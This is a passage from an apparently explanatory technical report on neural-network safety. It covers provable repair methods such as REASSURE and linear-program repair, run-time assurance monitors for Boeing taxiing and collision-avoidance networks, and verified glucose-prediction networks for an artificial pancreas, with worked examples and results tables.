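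They prefer statistics partly because formal verifiers could handle only small networks and mostly covered pixel changes, not changes in brightness or scale. Verifiers can now handle larger networks, but realistic changes to a picture remain hard to describe. Statistical evidence requires many tests when failures must be extremely rare. With simple random testing, engineers need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. They would need about 3 billion for a rate of one in a billion, the requirement in the Xwing example for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. The framework therefore gives the network a less critical task and relies on conventional software to check its output.

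## Networks repaired after a failed property

When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can try to repair the network. Fremont and colleagues found that retraining improved TaxiNet, but it did not guarantee a fix for any particular failure. Other methods guarantee that the known failures are fixed, but differ in how many other inputs the guarantee covers and how much they change outputs that were already correct.

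### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers retrain a network by adding the counterexamples, each with a correct answer, to the original training data and training again. Fine-tuning takes less computation because it continues from the existing weights and uses mainly the new examples. Neither method guarantees that the new weights satisfy the property, so a verifier has to check it again. If the verifier finds another counterexample, the engineers add that one and repeat the process, which may never end.

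*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) notes that the original data may be private or lost, and that retraining an image network can take days or weeks. Fine-tuning avoids both problems, but the network may forget much of what it learned from the original data.

### A repair to one neuron

A single neuron is enough to show how a repair can spread. Let x range from 0 to 1, and let

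y = ReLU(2x − 1).

The property says that y is at most 0.7 whenever x is at least 0.9. It fails, because x = 1 gives y = 1. Lowering the weight from 2 to 1.7 brings y down to exactly 0.7 at x = 1. Since y never falls as x rises, the property now holds for every x from 0.9 to 1. An engineer could also split the change between the two numbers, with a weight of 1.85 and a bias of −1.15:

| x | Original y | Weight changed by 0.3 | Weight and bias changed by 0.15 each |
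|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.515 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

No failure had been reported at x = 0.6, yet both repairs reduce the output there to zero or nearly zero. Both would violate a requirement that y be at least 0.1 at that point. Small changes to a network's parameters do not guarantee small changes in its behaviour. The second repair changes no parameter by more than 0.15, but it changes the output more than the first repair does at all the other inputs in the table.

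### The smallest change to the weights

A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches over inputs. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead fixed the inputs that the network got wrong and used a verifier to search for changes of at most δ to the weights of one layer. They lowered δ when the verifier found a suitable change and raised it when the verifier proved that none existed. The repaired network has the same shape and gives the right answers on those inputs, with close to the smallest possible change in that layer.

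The researchers tried to repair a whole property by alternating between verification and repair. They tested this on the ACAS Xu prototype network that violates property 8, which requires the network to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn. Each repair changed only one or two weights, by a few thousandths at most. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still trying to verify the third repaired network. The counterexamples lay far apart, so the fault was not confined to one small part of the input set.

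The same method made an image classifier much less accurate. Goldberger and colleagues used a digit classifier that its developers had trained to give odd answers to 100 secret images, which can serve as proof of ownership. When they minimised the largest change to any weight, changing the answer to one of these images cut average accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 87%. Changing five answers cut it to 59%, and changing all 100 cut it to 5%, worse than guessing. Minimising the total change instead left average accuracy at 94% after one changed answer, but accuracy fell to 56% in the worst case.

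### A linear program over one layer

Repair is hard to compute because a weight affects both the slope of the output and the point where a ReLU switches on. In the one-neuron example, lowering the weight to 1.7 also moved that point from x = 0.5 to about 0.59.

Changing a weight in a ReLU network can affect both which ReLUs are active and the output computed with that activation pattern. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are active. The second copy uses that pattern to compute the output, and only its weights change. For any fixed input, the output is then a linear function of the changes in any one layer. A linear-programming solver can quickly find the smallest repair in that layer or prove that none exists.

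In their example, a small network gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. If Δ₂ and Δ₃ are changes to two weights and Δ₄ is a change to a bias, the repaired outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂,

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The first requirement is met only if Δ₂ is at least 0.6. This change alone moves the second output from −1 to −1.9, further from its target, so the solver has to handle both points together. Setting Δ₃ and Δ₄ to 0.68 raises the second output to −0.2.

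The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. As long as no ReLU switches, the output is linear, so checking the corners of such a region covers every point inside it. For networks the size of the ACAS Xu prototypes, however, the available tools could list these regions only along lines and planes. Property 8 involves five inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the network on ten planes that cut through its input set. They also repaired an image classifier on 752 difficult photographs, and a digit classifier on 100 lines that each run from a clear image to the same image in artificial fog:

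| Task and method | Inputs to repair | Unseen inputs of the same kind | Losses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 8, linear program | Every point on ten planes correct | 5,176 of 5,466 violations fixed | None of 5,466 correct points |
| Property 8, fine-tuning | Errors in a sample rose from 3 to 181 | 5,250 of 5,466 fixed | 650 of 5,466 correct points |
| Photographs, linear program | All 752 correct | Not measured | 5.3 percentage points |
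| Photographs, fine-tuning | All 752 correct | Not measured | 13.4 to 15.4 points |
| Foggy digits, linear program | Every point on 100 lines correct | Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 62.4% or 65.5%, depending on the layer | 2.4 or 5.9 points |
| Foggy digits, fine-tuning | No guarantee between sampled points | Accuracy rose to 57.2% or 79.5%, depending on the settings | 31.4 or 3.2 points |

The ACAS Xu repair took 21 seconds, but its proof covers only the ten planes, and 290 of the unseen violations remained. Property 8 is therefore still unproven for the repaired network. Running the network on all 752 photographs would give the same assurance as the proof of their repair, but the linear program also guarantees that the repair is the smallest possible in its layer.

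On the foggy digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better than the provable repair on unseen images. With other settings, fine-tuning reduced the network's accuracy on clear digits by almost a third, and one run on 50 lines left accuracy close to chance.

The two-copy design can also introduce sudden jumps. Suppose the neuron above has a second copy with a weight of 1.7. The first copy still switches on at x = 0.5, where the second copy computes 1.7 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.15, so the output drops there from 0 to −0.15. Such a jump would rule out the slope-limit proofs that Zakrzewski proposed for networks that replace tables.

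### Patches that act in the faulty region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that repairs a network without changing its original weights. REASSURE builds a small extra network, called a patch, and adds its output to that of the original. One part of the patch computes a linear correction for the region that contains the fault, and another part switches the correction off outside that region.

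Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

which must stay between 0 and 2. It exceeds 2 only in the region where both ReLUs are active. A correction of ½ − ½x₁ − x₂ in that region repairs it:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original y | Patched y | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | Violation |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 2.6 | 1.75 | Violation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | Same region, already acceptable |
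| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Outside the region |

The patch alters acceptable outputs if they share a region with a violation. The correction printed in the paper, −½x₁ − ½x₂, satisfies the upper limit but gives −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), below the lower limit. This is probably an error in the illustration, since the linear program enforces both limits, but it shows why the repaired network should be checked against the whole property.

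The patch fades out over a narrow strip, because switching the correction off abruptly would create a jump in the network's output. Fu and Li prove that if the strip is narrow enough, no neighbouring region changes from correct to incorrect. Regions that do not touch the patch keep the same outputs.

They tested the method on a HorizontalCAS network, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs. The property resembled property 5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise strong right. They found 87 faulty regions in the property's input set and patched them all in about 2.5 seconds. Because they had listed every faulty region, the repaired network satisfies the property throughout that set, at least in exact arithmetic. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% after the two-copy repair. All 79 regions that were correct for the mirror-image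 property, with the intruder on the right, stayed correct.

Patching raw images requires a very large number of constraints, so Fu and Li attached the patch near the output of a photograph classifier with about 60 million parameters. The guarantee that the patch leaves distant inputs alone therefore applies to the network's internal values, not to the photographs. The patch corrected all 50 chosen photographs and lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%.

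### Wider comparisons and newer methods

Published results for a repair method often come from data sets that suit it. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on five image classifiers under the same conditions. Methods that retrain the whole network raised accuracy by 0.17% on average, while methods that target a layer lowered it by 0.50% and those that target individual neurons lowered it by 1.01%. No method achieved the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct answers.

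The methods closest to formal verification were also the hardest to apply. REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, which many image networks lack. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) introduced 3M-DNN to extend Goldberger's approach to several layers. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on the largest network.

Some newer repair work relies on measured improvements rather than proofs. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that its repairs increased image classifiers' accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, often with little effect on performance on ordinary images. The repairs worked best against the attack they were designed for.

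*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the network's output and leaves its weights unchanged. In a lane-following example, a "perception contract" lists every position the car could be in when the network gives a particular estimate. The method discards positions outside a set already known to be safe and passes the riskiest remaining one, the farthest from the lane centre, to the controller. A theorem guarantees that the car stays in the safe set if its true position is always on the contract's list, an assumption that still has to be justified for a real camera.

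### Repairing driving perception against a list of risks

Japan's Engineerable AI project came closer to industry than these studies. Fuyuki Ishikawa of the National Institute of Informatics led it from January 2021 to March 2025, according to its final report, *機械学習を用いたシステムの高品質化・実用化を加速する "Engineerable AI"技術の開発*. The researchers worked with carmakers and safety specialists to rank a perception network's mistakes by the harm they could cause. A poster by Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka, *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, gives two example entries:

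| Mistake | Situation | Possible result | Risk level | Error rate | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian classified as motorcyclist | Pedestrian in front of the car | Car fails to brake and hits the pedestrian | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| Motorcyclist classified as pedestrian | Another vehicle close behind | Car brakes needlessly and the other vehicle hits it | 3 | 35% | No |

One of the project's methods, DistrRep, looks for the weights that contribute most to each type of mistake and searches for better values, changing a few dozen weights at most. It then merges the repairs, giving priority to the more dangerous mistakes. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI Repair Techniques* (2023) reports that merged repairs outperformed a single repair aimed at all mistakes together. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which uses earlier versions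 of the network saved during training to decide which weights to change without causing new mistakes.

The project's guarantees are based on measurements rather than proofs. The National Institute of Informatics' press release, *画像識別 AI の誤識別リスクを効果的・効率的に低減する技術を開発* (2023), describes a prototype benchmark with 12 types of mistake at three risk levels, and reports that repairs lowered the overall risk while meeting many safety requirements. The example table sets an acceptable error rate of 4% even for the more dangerous mistake, whereas a proof would rule out all errors within its input set. Unlike a proof about small pixel changes, however, the benchmark addresses the mistakes that matter on the road.

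A later study by You and colleagues found limits to both methods. DistrRep applies only where some mistakes matter more than others. NeuRecover failed on one data set because the saved versions of the network were too similar, and the researchers could not use it on another because they had none.

In 2023 the institute was still planning trials tailored to individual companies, and none of these accounts reports a repaired network in a production car. The other studies also document no provably repaired network in service and no authority that accepted a repair proof as evidence. You et al. cite an interview study in which practitioners said that industry had not adopted such methods. The practitioners doubted the published evaluations and feared that repairs would damage other properties.

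### Why a repair reopens approval

A proof applies to one set of weights. The ACAS Xu network that violates property 8 also has proofs of properties 3 and 4, but these no longer apply once a repair changes its last layer. A REASSURE patch preserves more proofs, because those about regions it does not touch remain valid. Closed-loop proofs are harder to preserve, because one changed advisory sends the aircraft through different states and engineers would have to check the encounter again.

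Engineers also need to check a repaired network for rounding errors, because the smallest repair often stops exactly at the limit, where a tiny numerical error can bring the violation back. If a neuron's output must not exceed 0.7, for example, they can leave a margin by repairing to a limit of 0.69, but this requires a larger change elsewhere.

Much of the certification evidence that Agogino and colleagues listed for NASA also depends on the weights, so engineers would have to produce it again. After a provable repair, the documented training process no longer fully accounts for the weights, because a solver set some of them. An authority might reasonably ask for less new evidence after a small patch than after full retraining, but the repair papers do not establish how much would be enough.

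Users may also need to adjust. You et al. give the example of doctors who have learned when to distrust a diagnostic network. An updated network may be more accurate overall but make mistakes in cases the old one got right, where its users no longer think to check.

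## Run-time monitors around networks that were not fully proved

When engineers cannot prove that a network is safe, they can try to prove that the rest of the system will intervene before the network causes harm. This is called run-time assurance. The network proposes a command, and a monitor checks whether following it would keep the system safe. A switch then passes on either that command or a simpler manoeuvre that a backup controller has ready. The ACAS Xu hybrid that falls back on part of the original table works on the same principle.

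The proof now concerns the monitor, the backup and the switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that, in principle, it holds whatever the network does. It doesn't get harder as the network grows, and engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the network itself, even with a monitor in place.

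The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16 fighters, is a run-time monitor for a human pilot rather than a network. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no neural network, and calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose run-time assurance because neural controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

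### When the monitor must switch

A monitor that acts only after a safety limit is broken is useless, and even one that acts when the limit is close may be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

The monitor must therefore switch while the backup can still avoid the hazard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, state this precisely. Let φ(t, x) be the state the system reaches if the backup takes over in state x and flies for t seconds. The state x is recoverable if

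- φ(t, x) obeys every safety limit for all t from 0 to some time T, and
- φ(T, x) lies in a set of states where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as level flight at a safe height.

A monitor that runs once a second must also predict whether the state will still be recoverable at the next check, and let the network's command through only if it will.

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 100 metres per second each, so the closing speed is 200. They must stay 600 metres apart. The backup turns at 3 degrees per second, which takes about 16 seconds to move the aircraft 600 metres sideways. Another 2 seconds can pass before the turn starts, one until the next check and one while the autopilot responds. A safe switching distance is

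200 × (2 + 16) = 3,600 metres.

If the monitor switches later, the same backup manoeuvre is no longer enough:

| Distance when the monitor switches (m) | Closest approach (m) |
|---|---|
| 3,600 | about 650 |
| 3,000 | about 430 |
| 2,000 | about 170 |

When the aircraft are 3,000 metres apart, five times the required separation, the backup can no longer keep them 600 metres apart. A monitor that wrongly measured the closing speed as 150 metres per second would switch to the backup at 2,700 metres, and the aircraft would pass about 340 metres apart. The calculation also assumes that the intruder keeps flying straight.

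Engineers normally have to prove that the backup works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) relaxes this requirement. The backup produces a complete sequence of commands, and the system relies on that sequence only after checking that it leads to a permanently safe state. In one test, the backup was a version of ACAS Xu that had been extended to several aircraft but not proved correct. The check can reject a bad sequence, but it still needs an accurate model of how all the aircraft will move.

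### Boeing's taxiing network under supervision

Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put run-time monitors around Boeing's networks. Collins Aerospace worked on it with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Their first demonstration used Boeing's taxiing platform, on which a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line.

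*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three separate checks on that estimate. The preferred one tracks the aircraft's position from satellite-measured velocity. A conventional vision program, which looks for the painted line, takes over when the satellite signal is missing or less accurate. If both are unavailable, the system falls back on accelerometers. Their position errors grow quickly because the system adds up acceleration twice to get a position. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 2 metres after 20, which is more than the 1.5 metres Boeing allowed.

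The backup orders the aircraft to slow down or halt, depending on where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked, but does not steer. Slowing first shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on a runway. The team generated from formal specifications both the software that selects a monitor and the software that issues these orders, with a proof that each meets its specification. That proof covers the decision logic, but not the satellite receiver or the camera.

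To provoke failures, the team trained the network on morning pictures only and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also trained a version on afternoon pictures only and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The defects were deliberate and easy to anticipate, so these runs test the switching better than they test the range of faults the monitors can detect.

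### The avoidance network that flew

The programme's next problem was a network that plans a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes Boeing's version. The network has two hidden layers of 256 nodes and eight inputs: the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the other aircraft and to the next safe point on the route. Boeing trained it by trial and error over 100 million steps in a simplified two-dimensional simulator. The simulator limited the aircraft to 100 metres per second and 3 degrees of turn per second, the figures in the example above, and assumed that sensors were perfect and that the other aircraft never reacted.

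The network's raw commands made the aircraft oscillate, so an ordinary autopilot flies the aircraft instead. The system applies the network repeatedly inside the simulator and turns the simulated flight into 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for the autopilot to follow. The plan takes less than 60 milliseconds to produce and covers 400 seconds, so a monitor can examine the whole manoeuvre before the aircraft begins it.

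In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the aircraft avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the intruder already too close. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network needed a safety layer.

Cong Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analysed a Boeing avoidance network with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Cofer summarises two results:

- When both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart, the own aircraft always turns away from the intruder.
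- When an intruder approaches and is already at the minimum distance, the own aircraft does not always turn away.

The first result is an open-loop proof about particular encounter geometries, so it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stay far enough apart. The second is a counterexample in the region where the simulations also went wrong. A monitor has to keep the aircraft out of that situation, because if it waits until they reach the minimum distance, the backup has no time left to act.

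The avoidance system flew in 2021 on a Cessna 208 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. In Cofer's description, an alert about another aircraft prompts both the network and a conventional backup planner to propose a route. The monitor predicts the intruder's track and its own aircraft's track under each plan, checks whether the two aircraft stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. Cofer lists four scenarios: ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell, a deliberately defective network, and a new plan requested partway through to extend the prediction. The slides do not distinguish the scenarios the team flew from those it may only have simulated.

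The flown network and the one analysed with Marabou are probably versions of the same system, because Osipychev worked on both, both came out of the DARPA programme, and Cofer presents them together. But neither Cofer nor Osipychev and colleagues say that the weights were identical, so the proof may not apply to the network that flew. They also do not report how many encounters the team flew or how often the monitor chose the backup. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), a talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference, presented the flight as one in which run-time assurance guaranteed that no unintended behaviour would occur. Any such guarantee has to come from the monitor's logic and assumptions rather than from the flight. The network therefore counts as tried on hardware, but none of these accounts reports that it entered service or that an authority approved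 it for ordinary use.

### When the alarm is itself a network

Kouvaros and colleagues used the verifier Venus to analyse a Boeing landing network, though not the one that flew. The aircraft abandons the landing if the network puts the probability of a collision with any vehicle on the ground above 0.75. Because the network serves as a monitor and does not plan a route, its most dangerous error is a missed warning.

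Kouvaros and colleagues used Venus to test 50 safe cases and 50 collision cases that the network had judged correctly, letting all eight inputs vary at once. No change of up to 1.5 per input caused a false alarm in the safe cases. A change of 0.05 could suppress the warning in two of the collision cases, and a change of 1.5 could suppress it in five. They suggest that some of these failures may be harmless, because larger changes may create situations where the aircraft could land safely. A simple monitor based on distance and speed would be easier to check, but it might trigger many more unnecessary go-arounds.

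### Shared sensors and needless switches

A monitor can fail if its inputs are wrong or incomplete. The avoidance network received the intruder's position from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own satellite position, and Cofer's diagram of the flight arrangement shows no other source. Neither the network nor the monitor would detect an aircraft without a working transmitter. The taxiing system was better protected because its three checks used different sensors. Like any closed-loop proof, the guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion. Engineers can add margins to allow for errors in the model, but each margin makes the monitor switch earlier.

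An early switch to the backup takes all control away from a pilot or network that might have managed without it. Singletary and colleagues built a system that instead mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. When the aircraft is far from a limit, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the aircraft approaches the limit, the backup's share rises smoothly, up to 100% if necessary. They tested the system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on acceleration, altitude and position. It enforced every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. In these tests the system supervised a human pilot, but its designers also intend it for AI controllers.

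Companies are now building such systems for AI pilots. Logan (2025) describes one that Shield AI is developing for its Hivemind software. It has several monitors, and its design is based on ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

In a 2020 presentation, Cofer asked whether the monitor and the backup can be simpler than the network. For collision avoidance they can, because distance and speed are enough to predict a loss of separation. Perception is harder, because a monitor that reliably caught every missed pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which nobody has. The taxiing aircraft could compare the network's output with satellite navigation and stop if the two differed, but an aircraft on final approach cannot stop, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

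Engineers therefore often monitor the network's inputs or internal values for signs of an unfamiliar picture, as in the Audi and Daedalean projects. Such a monitor can raise a false alarm on an ordinary picture or miss an unfamiliar one, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other.

The Boeing image classifier in the Venus study had a built-in monitor. The classifier learned to recognise vehicles and people, and reported a "novel object" when neither score was high enough. Boeing tested it with pictures of aeroplanes. The chosen thresholds gave a false-alarm rate of 20% and an overall prediction error of 30%. Venus found a tiny change to one picture of a vehicle that made the classifier report a novel object, so an attacker could trigger the alarm on purpose.

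Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, describe a monitor that makes many slightly altered copies of a picture, runs the network on each, and counts how many receive the same label as the original. If too few do, it flags the picture for a person to examine. The idea is that small random changes usually leave a correct answer intact but often change one produced by an attack. The researchers set the threshold using ordinary pictures and pictures altered by known attacks, and report very high success for some categories of object but not all. If a network confidently mistakes a fogbound river for a runway, it might give the same wrong answer for every copy, and the monitor would not flag the picture.

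Even a monitor with a low error rate can raise too many false alarms when the camera runs continuously. At six pictures a second, the rate in Daedalean's landing system, a monitor checks 21,600 pictures an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, it raises about 216 false alarms an hour. If one picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about two alarms an hour are real. Engineers can require several flagged pictures in a row before the system reacts, but this helps less when errors persist from one picture to the next. It also delays the switch. Waiting for 12 pictures takes two seconds, during which the aircraft in the earlier example come 400 metres closer.

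## Medical devices: glucose control, surgical navigation and imaging

Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks that predict blood glucose. A different network, which has no published proof, has dosed insulin for people in clinical trials. Insulin delivery therefore lets readers closely compare what verifiers can prove with the evidence regulators have wanted before a network is used on patients.

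### The insulin loop

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas supplies it automatically. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Lower levels can cause unconsciousness or death, and higher levels damage organs over time.

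Glucose is difficult to control because insulin acts with a delay. According to *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, 2018), insulin typically takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the bloodstream, acts most strongly after about 75 minutes and persists for up to four hours. By the time one dose peaks, the controller has made about 15 further decisions. If it reacted only to the latest reading, it would keep adding insulin before the earlier doses had worked. Many designs therefore use model predictive control (MPC), which predicts how glucose would respond to different doses, picks the best plan, delivers its first dose and plans again at the next reading.

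An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what is already in the body, so a run-time monitor that shuts off the pump is a much weaker backup than an aircraft's avoidance turn. Commercial systems also lack glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so after an overdose the patient has to eat or drink something sugary.

### Limits on predicted glucose

Dutta and colleagues trained three networks for each patient, each with two hidden layers of eight nodes. The networks read three hours of glucose and insulin data and predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. One predicts the average, another predicts a high level that the true value should exceed at most 5% of the time, and the third predicts a low level that the true value should fall below at most 20% of the time. The researchers also tried 5% for the low level, but that network was too inaccurate to use, so the limit is weaker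 for low glucose, where a mistake is most dangerous.

The controller encodes the networks with variables that must be 0 or 1, as a mixed-integer verifier does, but searches for an insulin schedule instead of a counterexample. The schedule must keep the low glucose prediction at or above 70 mg/dL and the high prediction at or below 210 mg/dL, without exceeding a cap on total insulin. This guarantees that the predicted levels stay within the limits, but not that the actual levels will if the patient's body responds differently from the networks.

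The researchers tested the controller only in simulation:

| Simulated patients | Runs | Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | Runs with low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, each represented by a second network trained on the same patient's data | 1,500 | 68.9% | 2.7% |
| 6, represented by equations from a standard diabetes simulator | 1,080 | 92.95% | 2% |

With the networks based on real patients, about 6% of the optimisation problems had no acceptable schedule, and the controller delivered no insulin. In roughly a third of those runs, simulated glucose eventually began to swing by more than 20 mg/dL every five minutes. Many of these swings followed a sudden jump in the sensor data, probably from recalibration. The swings never began in the first 135 minutes, so Dutta and colleagues expected regular updates with new readings to prevent serious trouble.

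### More insulin must not raise glucose

A glucose model can be accurate on average and still wrongly predict that insulin raises glucose. This can happen when the model lacks reliable information about meals, because people usually take a large dose of insulin just before eating, and the meal then raises their glucose. A controller using that model might respond to dangerously low glucose by giving more insulin.

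*Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) checks whether three networks trained on data from real patients wrongly predict higher glucose when given more insulin. Each network has two hidden layers and uses seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past 30 minutes to predict glucose an hour ahead. The property is that raising any one dose by up to 0.1 units, with all other inputs unchanged, never raises the prediction.

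This property compares two runs of the network. The team gave two copies the same inputs except for one insulin dose, then used mixed-integer programming to find the largest possible difference between their outputs. These glucose networks are small enough to let both inputs vary, whereas Kirov and colleagues had to fix one when they checked Collins Aerospace's bearing-life estimator.

| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value | More insulin never raises the prediction |
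|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | Violated |
| Network with separate first-layer nodes for glucose and insulin | 47 | 62% | Violated |
| Same design, with limits on the insulin weights | 46 | 61% | Proved |
| No network: assume glucose will not change | 56 | 58% | True, because it ignores insulin |

In the two faulty networks, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. One counterexample uses glucose readings from the clinical trial that end at 43 mg/dL, a dangerously low level. Raising an earlier insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raises the predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL. The violations were larger at low and normal glucose than at high glucose, and only 6% of the training readings were low.

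The same counterexample falls outside the input set that Kushner and colleagues used for their first analysis. They allowed glucose to change by at most 25 mg/dL in five minutes, which they considered physiologically reasonable, but the trial readings fall from 72 to 43, a drop of 29. A proof over that set would not have covered these readings, even though a controller would have received them whether the fall was real or a sensor error. The team's second analysis replaced the limits with 10,800 recorded glucose histories, which included these readings.

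The third network avoids this problem because its guarantee comes from its weights. Training forces the weights on insulin to be zero or negative in the first layer, and the later weights on the same paths to be zero or positive. A tiny network of this kind might compute

predicted glucose = 60 + 3 × ReLU(40 − 2I),

where I is the insulin dose. The prediction is 180 with no insulin and 150 with 5 units. Above 20 units it stays at 60, but no dose can make it rise. The argument holds for every input in exact arithmetic, including readings outside the training data.

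As with the bearing-life estimator, monotonicity does not guarantee accuracy. A controller relying on a model whose predictions do not depend on insulin, like the one in the last row of the table, would not detect the danger of a large dose. With a typical error of 46 mg/dL, the proved network could predict 100 mg/dL when the true value will be 54. The property also holds only if everything except insulin stays the same, so it does not cover an unexpected meal or a run.

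*Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* also builds the guarantee into the model, by dividing the possible states into regions and forcing the network's output to stay within calculated bounds in each one. One of its case studies is an artificial pancreas. The bounds come from a reference model, so a mistake in that model would carry over to the guarantee.

### Proofs that include the patient

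Even a correct dose can become harmful when repeated. Suppose each dose of a drug raises its concentration in the blood by 10 units, and a fraction r remains when the next dose arrives. The peaks are

10, 10(1 + r), 10(1 + r + r²), …

and never exceed 10 / (1 − r). If half the drug remains, the limit is 20. In a patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly, so that 80% remains, it is 50. A proof that the network never recommends more than one standard dose at a time would hold for both patients but could be unsafe for the second.

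*Vancomycert* (Sirman, 2026) addresses this gap for a drug-delivery system. The network verifier Marabou checks properties of the network that can be written as linear constraints. It cannot handle the nonlinear equations for drug concentration, an unlimited number of doses, or absorption and elimination rates that vary with age, weight and kidney function. An interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and a computer checks each step, handles these. The algebra above is a simple example of an argument that covers infinitely many doses. The result still depends on the equations used to model the body and on the ranges chosen for the patient's parameters.

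Simulated patients are another way to account for the patient's body. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a safety case for a glucose predictor trained on 30 virtual patients, each simulated for 40 days. The researchers used formal verification for eight requirements and testing for a broader one. They gave each of the two hidden layers eight nodes, partly because larger networks are harder to verify. The simulator is a version of the University of Virginia–Padova model, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal trials for new insulin controllers. The FDA's acceptance concerns this use before human trials, so it does not extend to a proof about a network trained on the simulator's output.

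### The network that dosed insulin

Between May and September 2023, the University of Virginia ran what it describes as the first clinical trial of a neural-network artificial pancreas. The team trained the network to copy the decisions of its existing conventional MPC algorithm. Study director Boris Kovatchev said in the Consultant360 interview *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency* that the network did not learn from participants during the trial.

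Fifteen adults used both controllers in random order, for 18 hours each, in a supervised hotel. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, gives the results:

| Measure | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Computation | One-sixth | – |

Over 18 hours, time below 70 mg/dL differs by about a minute per person. The main benefit is that the network requires less computation, so it could run on an insulin pump with a weak processor.

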